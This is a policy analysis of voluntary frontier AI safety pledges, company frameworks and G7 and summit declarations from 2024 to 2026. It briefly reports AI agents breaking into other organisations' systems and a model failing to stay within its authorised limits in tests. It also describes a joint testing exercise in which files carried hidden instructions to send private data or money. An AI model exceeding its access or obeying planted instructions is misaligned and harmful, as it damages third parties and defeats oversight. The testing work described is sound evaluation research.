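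Several frameworks also make a company's duties depend on what its competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors have already released. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the researchers assessed, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. The Seoul text has no such exception. These clauses have some justification, because holding back a model does little to protect anyone if an equally dangerous one is already available, and a fixed threshold penalises the company that respects it. But if every developer measures itself against the others, one reckless release lowers the standard for all of them.

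### Changed documents and late ones

The commitments let a company change its approach if it gives public reasons. Stelling and colleagues compared two frameworks before and after a revision and found that both had become weaker in places without a clear justification. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a model that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The next version compares progress with "historical rates" without giving a figure.

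The xAI case is more troubling. xAI's draft framework in February set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document on a model's abilities and safety tests, although it had promised to share evaluation results. A threshold seems of little use if a developer can drop it a month after exceeding it, though a draft threshold may not bind anyone and xAI may have had good reasons for removing it.

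The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. It published a short model card on 16 April and fuller safety results on 28 April. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and confirmed that the British institute had received the model only after the release.

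Google has the stronger argument on the wording of the commitments. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and to report capabilities publicly, but they set no deadline for the report and agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". A company that tests a model thoroughly and publishes the results a month later can therefore still comply. Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker defence, since the commitments make no exception for experimental releases and the public could already use the model. The parliamentarians' complaint is strongest as a criticism of the pledge itself, because for a month nobody outside Google and its chosen testers could tell whether Google had kept its promise to assess the risks first.

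### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, consisted of if-then rules. If a model passed a certain level of capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The companies later made a similar pledge at Seoul.

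On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.

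The second difficulty was political. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for the highest levels were also beyond the ability of any single company. Anthropic's examples include a security standard meant to withstand the most capable states. The research institute RAND calls meeting that standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it says this would have undermined the policy's purpose. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

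Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to the models of February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and its changelog shows four further versions by 8 July.

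*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI developer worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. This is a serious objection, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. If a company may withdraw the promise when competition intensifies, competitors and governments can't base their plans on it.

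It is less clear whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul pledge. The clause on changes covers the companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise in paragraph IV not to deploy an intolerably risky model. Read literally, the clause allows a company to revise even that promise if it explains why, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with extensive public reasoning. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds but must still stop if it fails to do so. Under the commitments, nobody is responsible for choosing between these readings, so neither government that announced the pledge had to declare a breach.

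### Why developers held models back in 2026

Several developers paused work or withheld models later that year. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is the simplest to explain, since it followed the US government's order.

The pauses in August followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Both companies had strong reasons to stop even without a pledge, because a developer whose software attacks another business faces lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers.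 Anthropic had also dropped its general promise to pause six months before it paused this work.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra looks more like the procedure the companies agreed to at Seoul. In August 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its own framework, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. Axios reported that OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It began a restricted release on 3 September. OpenAI had tested the model against a threshold, added safeguards and gone ahead because it judged them sufficient. But it had adopted its framework before Seoul, so it might well have done the same without the pledge.

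Later in September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence that a developer will act on its own tests before releasing a model to the public. But OpenAI had just had another security incident with an agent in training and was under investigation in the Senate, so it is impossible to tell how much its promises influenced the decision. Meta's delay of a Muse model is harder still to assess, because Mark Zuckerberg attributed it in September to safety and security concerns without tying it to a threshold.

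### The network of government institutes

On the day the companies signed, ten countries and the European Union expressed a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. Their statement, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), places no duty on developers. The governments' cooperation might include sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together.

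The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul statement but are not separate members. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a renewed focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treats it as part of a wider trend.

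The new name narrows the network's stated purpose. It took away no power over developers, because the network never had any. The network's main joint work has been a series of tests. It published the results of the third in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Eight countries and the Commission took part. The list of participants does not include the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

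The exercise examined AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The tools were simulated so that nothing could cause real harm. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes some tasks in which the user asked outright for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the harmful task or ignored the hidden instruction.

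The results were poor. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the larger model passed about 57 per cent of tasks in its best language and the smaller one about 35 per cent. The best rates in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversation were around 99 per cent, though the models and topics were different. The testers also had other AI models judge the agents' behaviour, and these disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases.

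In the British-led part of the exercise, on hacking, faults in the test environment affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the agents failed. The faults may have made the two models tested look less capable than they were, though a more capable model could have worked around them. A developer with a similar fault in its own tests might believe that a dangerous model was below its safety threshold. If the institutes can agree on how to find such errors, companies and regulators will have better tests.

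The exercise could not do much more than this, and the organisers did not intend it to. They withheld the models' names because they aimed to improve testing methods, so customers cannot find out which products failed. The institutes can test a model without anyone's permission if its weights, the numbers that make it work, are openly available. To test a closed model before its release, they need the developer's consent, as Britain discovered after Bletchley. If a joint test showed that a model had crossed its developer's threshold, the institutes could tell the company and publish the result. The company would still decide whether to withdraw the model, unless a national law gave someone else that power.

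## The turn from safety to adoption in 2025

The Seoul signatories had to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its summit at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit. Over the following year, the G7 governments agreed texts on AI at three more meetings: the leaders' summit at Kananaskis in June, a ministers' meeting in Montréal in December and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The texts from all four meetings are mainly about spreading the use of AI and its benefits, and none obliges a developer to test a model or hold one back.

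### Paris: a short passage on safety and two refusals

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities. The first is wider access to AI. The second includes safety as one of seven qualities that AI should have. The other four concern innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation.

In a later paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which is about the weakest acknowledgement possible in a diplomatic text. They do not ask whether the companies had kept their promises, although the deadline for the frameworks fell on the summit's first day. They also leave out the shared risk thresholds that 27 nations had agreed at Seoul to develop. The only risks they undertake to keep working on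 are those to "information integrity", such as false news and faked images. The Hiroshima AI Process appears once, in a list of existing initiatives.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes the summit statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The statement does so in its acknowledgements, but the signatories asked nothing more of developers than had been asked at those summits.

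According to ANI (2025), 58 countries signed the summit statement, as did the European Union and the African Union, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The other five G7 members and China signed. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, so its wording was probably almost settled days before the summit opened.

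The two governments refused for different reasons. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. A stronger passage on dangerous models might have answered part of Britain's objection but would hardly have won over the United States.

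### Kananaskis: many commitments on AI, few on risk

The G7 leaders agreed joint statements at Kananaskis on AI, critical minerals, wildfires, quantum computing, migrant smuggling and transnational repression, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders sign joint statements on critical minerals, AI* (2025). President Trump left the summit a day early, but The Logic reported a consensus on AI, and no member declined to join the statement.

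The G7 governments promise in their *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (G7, 2025) to bring AI into public services faster, help small and medium-sized companies adopt it, plan for its electricity demand and widen access in developing countries. Through a "GovAI Grand Challenge", they would look for ways to overcome obstacles to using AI in government. An annex sets out a roadmap for smaller companies that includes help getting computing power and skilled staff.

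In their 2025 statement from Kananaskis, the G7 leaders say they want "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI". A year earlier, at their summit in Apulia, Italy, they had written "safe, secure and trustworthy". The word "safe" appears in the 2025 statement only in the title of a 2024 action plan about AI at work. The statement also omits two promises the leaders made at Apulia, to build on the results of the Seoul summit and to deepen coordination between their AI institutes.

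In 2025, the G7 leaders gave the Hiroshima process a new purpose. They wanted to use its results to give businesses and consumers the confidence to adopt AI, and they promised to "raise awareness" of the reporting framework. Raising awareness is a task for governments, and the leaders did not call on developers to fill in the framework's questionnaire.

By number of commitments, AI was more prominent at Kananaskis in 2025 than at any previous G7 summit. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which counts the separate commitments in each summit's texts, puts the digital share at Kananaskis at 47 per cent (Bitter 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) lists 70 digital commitments out of 148: 47 from the AI statement, 21 from the statement on quantum technologies, and one on each subject from the chair's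 summary. AI alone therefore accounted for 48 commitments, a little under a third of the total.

The digital share of commitments leapt to 47 per cent in 2025. Bitter describes this as the end of a rise that had continued at every summit since 2009, but Kirton's own table shows no steady trend. Across the six earlier summits for which it gives both a digital count and a total, the share was zero in 2020, when there were five commitments, and between 6 and 9 per cent in the other five years. The leap is partly due to Canada's choice of a few short statements, which cut the total from 465 commitments in 2024 to 148. But the number of digital commitments also more than doubled, from 33 to 70.

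This count gives every promise the same weight, so "We will power AI now and into the future" is one commitment, as is the promise of a work plan on energy by the end of the year. Kirton also sorted the commitments by whether they recognised any risk. Of the 24 AI commitments made at Charlevoix in 2018, 21 did, compared with eight of the 47 made at Kananaskis. Those eight concern matters such as privacy, intellectual property, workers and "negative externalities". None is about a model that could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

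Kirton approves of the new emphasis and calls it deliberate. He wrote the paper for a lunch discussion that Amazon's cloud business helped to organise, though his counts are easy to check against the texts. The governments largely kept their digital commitments, with average compliance of 91 per cent by the G7 Research Group's scoring, but those commitments were about their own programmes.

### Montréal: guidance for readers of the reports

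The industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December 2025. The UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) lists the four headings of their declaration as AI for growth, quantum technologies, the digital economy and supply chain security, with none for frontier AI.

In their declaration (G7, 2025), the ministers go slightly further than their leaders had. They recognise a need to increase trust in AI systems, "including how they are developed and deployed", and mention risk-based approaches as one way to do so. They credit the Hiroshima reporting framework with reinforcing accountability through "voluntary actions by AI providers" and note an interest in its continued uptake. They also encourage the OECD to publish guidance to help people understand the companies' reports.

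The request for clearer guidance addresses a weakness, since most of the first reports were hard to compare. But even then, readers cannot tell whether a company ran the tests it describes. The ministers did not ask for verification or mention the Seoul pledges, thresholds or tests for dangerous capabilities. They published a toolkit to help smaller businesses deploy AI responsibly, but its users mostly buy AI from other companies and have little say in how developers test their models.

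All the G7 members agreed to the declaration.

### New Delhi: everyone signs

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that India published the summit's declaration late on Saturday, 21 February 2026, a day later than expected. It had 88 supporters at the time. The official list (AI Impact Summit, 2026) now has 92, including China, Russia, the European Union and all seven G7 members. The two governments that had refused to sign in Paris both supported this declaration.

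The declaration they joined contains less about safety. It does not use the words "safe" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". They also recognise a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary, non-binding shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The declaration does not name the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments.

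Companies made a separate pair of promises in New Delhi, called the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (The Asia Group, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers as participants.

The first promise is to study how people and businesses use AI and to publish anonymous, aggregated results by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. Governments could use the results to see how AI affects jobs and productivity. The second is to improve how models are tested in languages and cultural settings that existing tests cover poorly. The companies will work with governments and local groups on data and benchmarks, but they keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments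 to include Global South* (2026).

The second promise is somewhat relevant to safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil or Swahili. But a company can keep the promise by measuring how well a model answers ordinary questions, without testing whether it refuses dangerous ones. The pledge also sets no minimum score that a model should reach before release.

The pledge leaves much open even on language. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it a large step forward but explain how a company could reduce it to a box-ticking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Developers often translate tests from English, and a translated test of medical knowledge may leave out the questions that people in India ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common there than in the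 West. Bhatia and colleagues want evaluators independent of the companies and regular publication of the results.

The Asia Group expects the companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework. Meta took part in the New Delhi commitments but had filed no Hiroshima report by the end of November 2026, so its progress could not be checked through that framework.

### What the governments dropped, kept and added

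| Text | Wording on safety | Tests of frontier models | Hiroshima process | G7 members that declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy"; commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits | None; notes the companies' earlier pledges | Named in a list | United States, United Kingdom |
| Kananaskis, June 2025 | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" | None | Raise awareness of the reporting framework | None |
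| Montréal, December 2025 | "secure, responsible and trustworthy"; risk-based approaches | None | Recognise the framework; guidance on reading the reports | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust"; voluntary measures by industry | None | Not named | None |

The texts after Paris do not mention Seoul. The Hiroshima process still appears in the two G7 texts, but there it has become a way to reassure customers. None of the four texts contains the Hiroshima code's list of dangers, which includes biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Most of what the governments added was help for users of AI, such as blueprints, toolkits and shared computing resources.

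The last column suggests that the United States signs texts that leave safety out, but safety may not be the only factor. Other features of the Paris statement could have put off an American government, including its emphasis on sustainability and on avoiding market concentration. Britain wanted more about security. Still, a host who wanted every G7 government to sign could see that texts that left safety out had worked.

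### Why governments turned to adoption

Growth is the reason the governments gave most openly. The Kananaskis leaders call small and medium-sized enterprises the backbone of their economies and want them to gain from AI. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, and Nolan reports that the New Delhi event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

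The United States opposed international rules just as openly. In his New Delhi speech, Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology instead. Because a G7 text needs every member's consent, this position limited what Canada could have obtained at Kananaskis.

The texts mention competition with China less than the commentary on them does. Kirton argues that Trump, Macron and the British and EU leaders could agree in 2025 because they all worried about China's progress in AI and were increasingly aware that they could not respond to it alone. The smaller powers also worried about the United States. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, said in New Delhi that every organisation using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". A government that fears losing access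 to foreign models has a strong reason to focus on building or securing its own supply, and less reason to press for rules that might slow its domestic companies.

Governments left the least evidence of doubting the risks themselves. The closest is a clause in the New Delhi declaration, where the participants say that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". A government could easily sign that whether it was unsure the danger was real or was convinced of it and only wanted more research.

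In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) offer a further explanation. AI was improving so fast, they say, that governments turned to competing over its benefits. The two analysts at the research institute RAND Europe wrote this as a criticism six days after the Kananaskis summit.

### The objections

Shamir and Khullar argued that no G7 member can manage the risk from AI by itself, because a company can train a model in one country and deploy it in another, and the model may then do damage in a third. They thought the G7 was well placed to act because its members include leading developers and already work together on security. They proposed joint research on how to evaluate models, coordinated disclosure by companies based on the Hiroshima code, shared intelligence about attacks that use AI, and cooperation on export controls.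 None of this would have required a treaty, and most of it would have left the decision to release a model with the developer, so even the text these critics wanted would have fallen some way short of a binding commitment.

One objection to the Paris summit came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about the security risks of AI. Anthropic had signed the Seoul pledges, and a firm that accepts limits gains if governments hold its competitors to the same ones.

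In New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". They were "off the agenda" in the second sense, meaning that they were discussed without an agreed text. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was more hopeful. He told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign, and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

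### Did the silence weaken developers' promises?

Critics of the turn can point to the timing of several decisions by developers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report six weeks after the Paris summit, and a Fortune headline called this an "apparent violation" of the company's promises. xAI dropped its draft thresholds two months after the Kananaskis summit, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause three days after the New Delhi declaration appeared.

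There is also a plausible mechanism. A company that expects heads of government to ask about its safety framework every year has a reason to keep the framework respectable. Once they stop asking, it has less to lose by weakening it. Anthropic's own explanation gives this some support, since the company cited the American government's turn towards competitiveness as one of its reasons.

But the summit texts were a small part of what changed. Shamir and Khullar list several other developments from the first half of 2025. The European Union withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and the United States shelved a Biden-era framework for managing AI risk. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Competition between developers was also growing. Any of these could have made a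 company less careful, and the politics behind them also helped to shape the summit texts. A change of government in Washington, for example, could have led to both a bland statement at Kananaskis and a more relaxed attitude at a company, even if nobody at the company had read the statement.

The timing is also poor evidence. Developers were late in keeping promises even when safety was at the top of the summit agenda. The British institute, for example, had to wait for the access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The general climate might have caused Anthropic's change, but the New Delhi text can hardly have done so, because a company does not rewrite its main safety policy in three days.

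Meanwhile, much safety work went on without encouragement from a summit, including the first Hiroshima reports and the government institutes' third joint test. Before Kananaskis, Anthropic placed its new model, Claude Opus 4, under the second-highest level of its internal safety scale. In July, according to Kirton, Google promised to adopt the European Union's code of practice, and the law behind that code may explain the decision better than any communiqué.

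Anthropic tightened its safeguards and xAI loosened its framework within a few months of each other. Both companies faced the same summit texts, so the texts can't explain the difference. The texts might still have weakened safeguards on average, but no summit in 2025 used strong language on safety, so nobody can observe what the same companies would have done after one. About a dozen frameworks and four meetings are too few to separate the effect of the summits' silence on safety from everything else that happened that year.

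The Paris summit suggests that deadlines may influence companies. Governments there barely mentioned the safety frameworks, so the cluster that appeared around the summit probably owed more to the deadline that companies had accepted at Seoul. Governments did not set a new deadline at any of the next three meetings for the signatories that had missed it. The New Delhi commitments do include a deadline, the 2027 meeting in Geneva, but it is for data on how people use AI.

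## The digital ministers' meeting of May 2026

France announced four subjects for its year of G7 digital talks on 3 February 2026. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws, to a restricted group of users. The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and adopted a declaration that covers France's four subjects but does not name the model.

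### Why Mythos worried governments

Large programs contain unnoticed flaws, some of which let an outsider take over the computer. A defender who finds such a flaw can repair it, but an attacker who finds it first can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic built Mythos to help defenders, but cybersecurity experts feared that it could also speed up attacks on the systems it was meant to protect, The Straits Times reported. The National mentioned bank systems in particular. A bank has to test a repair before installing it on a payment system, and it has to repair every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one.

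Anthropic restricted Mythos to cybersecurity defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, and in May OpenAI gave only vetted security teams a preview of GPT-5.5 Cyber. This kept a dangerous tool from most people who might misuse it, but it also let each company decide which systems its model would help protect. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, citing the Financial Times, reports that by early June about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Japan, had access to the later Mythos 5 through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. They worked in fields such as energy, water, health and telecoms.

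A G7 government needed Anthropic's consent to get one of its hospitals or power companies access to the model, or to have its own experts test it. Only the United States had direct authority over Anthropic, as its order in June showed.

The other governments therefore worried that their own infrastructure would lose a means of defence if Anthropic restricted Mythos further, but also that more people could misuse the model if Anthropic admitted more users. A promise about "public release" would have resolved neither concern, because Anthropic had already deployed the model without releasing it to the public.

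### Seven rounds of talks

France's four subjects were safe AI, the spread of AI through the economy, the resilience and sustainability of the digital sector, and the protection of minors online. The French G7 presidency's *Présidence française du G7 filières finances et numérique* (2026) described the first as an attempt to build consensus on AI safety when awareness of the risks seemed to be fading. It gave malicious use and cybersecurity as examples, so the kind of danger Mythos posed was on the programme before the model came out.

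Officials held seven rounds of talks between late February and 27 May, according to the calendar in the French G7 presidency's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026). Five of the rounds came after the release of Mythos in early April, so officials had time to add a sentence about restricted models, though any new sentence needed every member's consent and could have reopened negotiation over others.

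Much of the bargaining was about the environmental theme. AFP's *Digital G7 discusses online child protection* (2026) reports that, according to the French finance ministry, the Americans had treated even the title "environmental impact of digital technology" as a "red line". France renamed the theme "supporting the resilience and performance of the digital sector".

Two days before the meeting, French officials told reporters that the United States was also unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players" (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*). The phrase could cover social media platforms and data centre operators as well as AI developers, so it does not prove that France had asked for a rule on releasing frontier models. But the United States would very probably have refused to discuss such a rule too.

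The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, knew about Mythos. At a Milken Institute (2026) event in May, an interviewer asked him how he was advising the government to use Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted as a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use. Kratsios replied that the question, "especially around Mythos", touched many areas of policy and needed breaking down.

Each theme had a 70-minute session, beginning with safe AI at 9.30. The timetable left ten minutes in the late afternoon for adopting the declaration, too little for ministers to redraft anything of substance. Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland attended as guests, as did the OECD and the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open source software. The French G7 presidency lists no frontier developer among the participants, so nobody present could have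 made a promise on a developer's behalf.

### The declaration on secure AI

The part of the declaration called "Promoting Secure AI" has three paragraphs. The table follows the G7 text in order.

| Subject | What the governments say or promise | Consequence for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | They recognise that AI may have design flaws and security weaknesses, and that malicious actors may misuse it | None |
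| Response to the risks | They favour a "pro-innovation approach", better government understanding of advanced AI, and technology that builds resilience | General encouragement to act responsibly |
| Hiroshima process | They commend the revised reporting framework and support wider participation | It may report, but does not have to |
| Risk assessment | They will start discussions to make different frameworks easier to understand and compare | Perhaps an invitation to take part |
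| Adoption | They will align their efforts through existing projects, and recognise that public purchasing guidelines can speed up adoption | None, unless a government puts conditions in a contract |
| AI-generated content | They plan more talks among national experts on how to detect it | None |

In this part, the ministers promised to start discussions on risk assessment, keep aligning their efforts and continue talks on detection. All three are tasks for governments. The word "release" does not appear, and "deployment" appears once, in a sentence about the opportunities that AI brings. The ministers want to encourage responsible approaches to "development, design and broad adoption", a list that omits a company's decision about whether its model is fit for release. Their predecessors in Montréal did mention how AI systems are deployed.

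The discussions on risk assessment could matter most for safe deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic rate their models on different scales, so when OpenAI rates a model "High", a government cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would describe the same danger in the same way. The discussions were to include members of the international network of government testing institutes, who have practical experience of such comparisons. The ministers did not specify whether they meant companies' risk assessment frameworks or national ones. On timing, they said only that the talks should begin during France's presidency, which ends in December 2026.

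In its press kit for the meeting, France asked for strong common language on AI safety, called safety a global common good and wrote that the European Union's protective legal framework should spread beyond Europe. It also considered it essential that the members recognise the danger of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological or explosive weapons. The ministers named all of these except explosives, which is more than the G7 had named at Kananaskis or Montréal. Their declaration mentions neither the global common good nor the European legal framework.

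The ministers called the Hiroshima reporting framework a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making risk assessment and reporting more coherent, and pointed to much broader participation by companies. Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, relaying Le Monde, reported that 56 new companies had joined the process, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Amazon. Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026) describes all 56 as French, but Google, OpenAI and Amazon are not. "New" is also misleading, since Google and OpenAI had both filed reports in 2025. In May the companies only pledged to report, and six months later Amazon and Mistral had not kept that pledge.

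Japan, which started the process, asked for more participants at the meeting. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) records that its state minister, Noriko Horiuchi, wanted to bring more developing countries into the Friends Group and more small and medium-sized firms into the reporting framework. Neither change would give a government more information about a model like Mythos.

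### A common vocabulary for open models

The ministers also approved a paper on what it means to call an AI model "open". A company can publish a model's weights while keeping the training data secret or forbidding certain uses. Some companies still advertise such models as open source, a practice the French presidency calls "open washing".

The G7 (2026) addresses its *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* to governments, model providers and researchers, among others. The paper consists of a statement on the economic benefits of openness and a set of principles, and the ministers encourage everyone concerned to choose their terms more carefully. The Open Source Initiative (2026) worked on the paper with the G7 for three months. RedMonk, a technology analyst firm, reads it as agreement that openness in AI is a spectrum, whereas traditional software is either open source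 or not.

A summary posted online by jomaris (2026) gives the main labels. A model has "Weights Available" if its weights come with a proprietary licence and "Open Weights" if they come with an open source one. For a model to count as "Open Source AI", its developer must also meet criteria close to the Open Source Initiative's definition, but with fewer accepted reasons for withholding training data.

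This has some bearing on safe release, because publishing weights is the only form of deployment that a developer cannot undo. Anyone can copy the files and try to remove the safeguards. The labels tell a user what the developer has shared and on what terms, but a model that is very good at breaking into networks could qualify for any of them. In its press kit, France called security criticisms of open models "non négligeables" (not negligible), but it described the risks as "supposed" and expected clearer terms to help such models spread.

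### Who asked for safe deployment, and what they got

The security of AI was the first item on the programme, but the release of frontier models was not a separate item. The French press kit, the British and Japanese governments' accounts, and AFP's reports from before and after the meeting do not mention Mythos. Ministers may still have discussed it privately, for example at the working lunch for heads of delegation. The G7's cybersecurity agencies had also discussed AI two days earlier in Paris, at a meeting hosted by the French agency, ANSSI, according to its *G7* (2026). No public remark by a minister shows that anyone raised the model on 29 May.

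France and Britain came closest to asking developers for safe-deployment commitments, but neither publicly asked them to promise to test models before deployment or to withhold any that failed. France wanted developers to share their risk management practices publicly through the Hiroshima process, and it obtained the new pledges to report. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that people would benefit from AI only if they trusted that it was "being developed safely and responsibly". In the UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, she also counts "ensuring AI is developed safely and responsibly" among the day's agreements, though the declaration contains nothing that would ensure this.

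The ministers were much more specific about children. They agreed on seven principles, including age checks, safety by design, and assessing and reducing risks. These have no legal force either, but the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said they would allow governments "to be far more demanding" towards platforms, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. The United States agreed to the principles, so it was willing to accept at least one text on how companies should behave, despite its unwillingness to discuss regulating them. France had announced in February that it wanted principles for protecting minors, which gave officials months to draft them, but it had announced nothing similar for frontier models.

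### The finance ministers

G7 finance ministers and central bank governors were scheduled to meet twice that spring, in Washington in the week of 13 April and in Paris on 18 and 19 May. Their programme was broad enough to cover a model like Mythos. France had included the effects of new technologies under financial stability, and it also wanted to open discussions on competition in the AI industry. The programme was written in February, so it does not show what the ministers later said about Mythos. But in June the leaders turned to finance officials, among others, to assess frontier models, so the concern was by then partly a matter for the finance track.

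Financial officials have the strongest incentive to prepare for a crisis because they would have to deal with it, whichever G7 track the subject formally belongs to. Banks depend on much of the same software, so one newly discovered flaw can expose many of them at once, and customers notice within hours if payments stop. In several G7 countries, the central bank also supervises commercial banks, so it can ask how quickly they repair flaws and require improvements. Digital ministers often have no comparable power.

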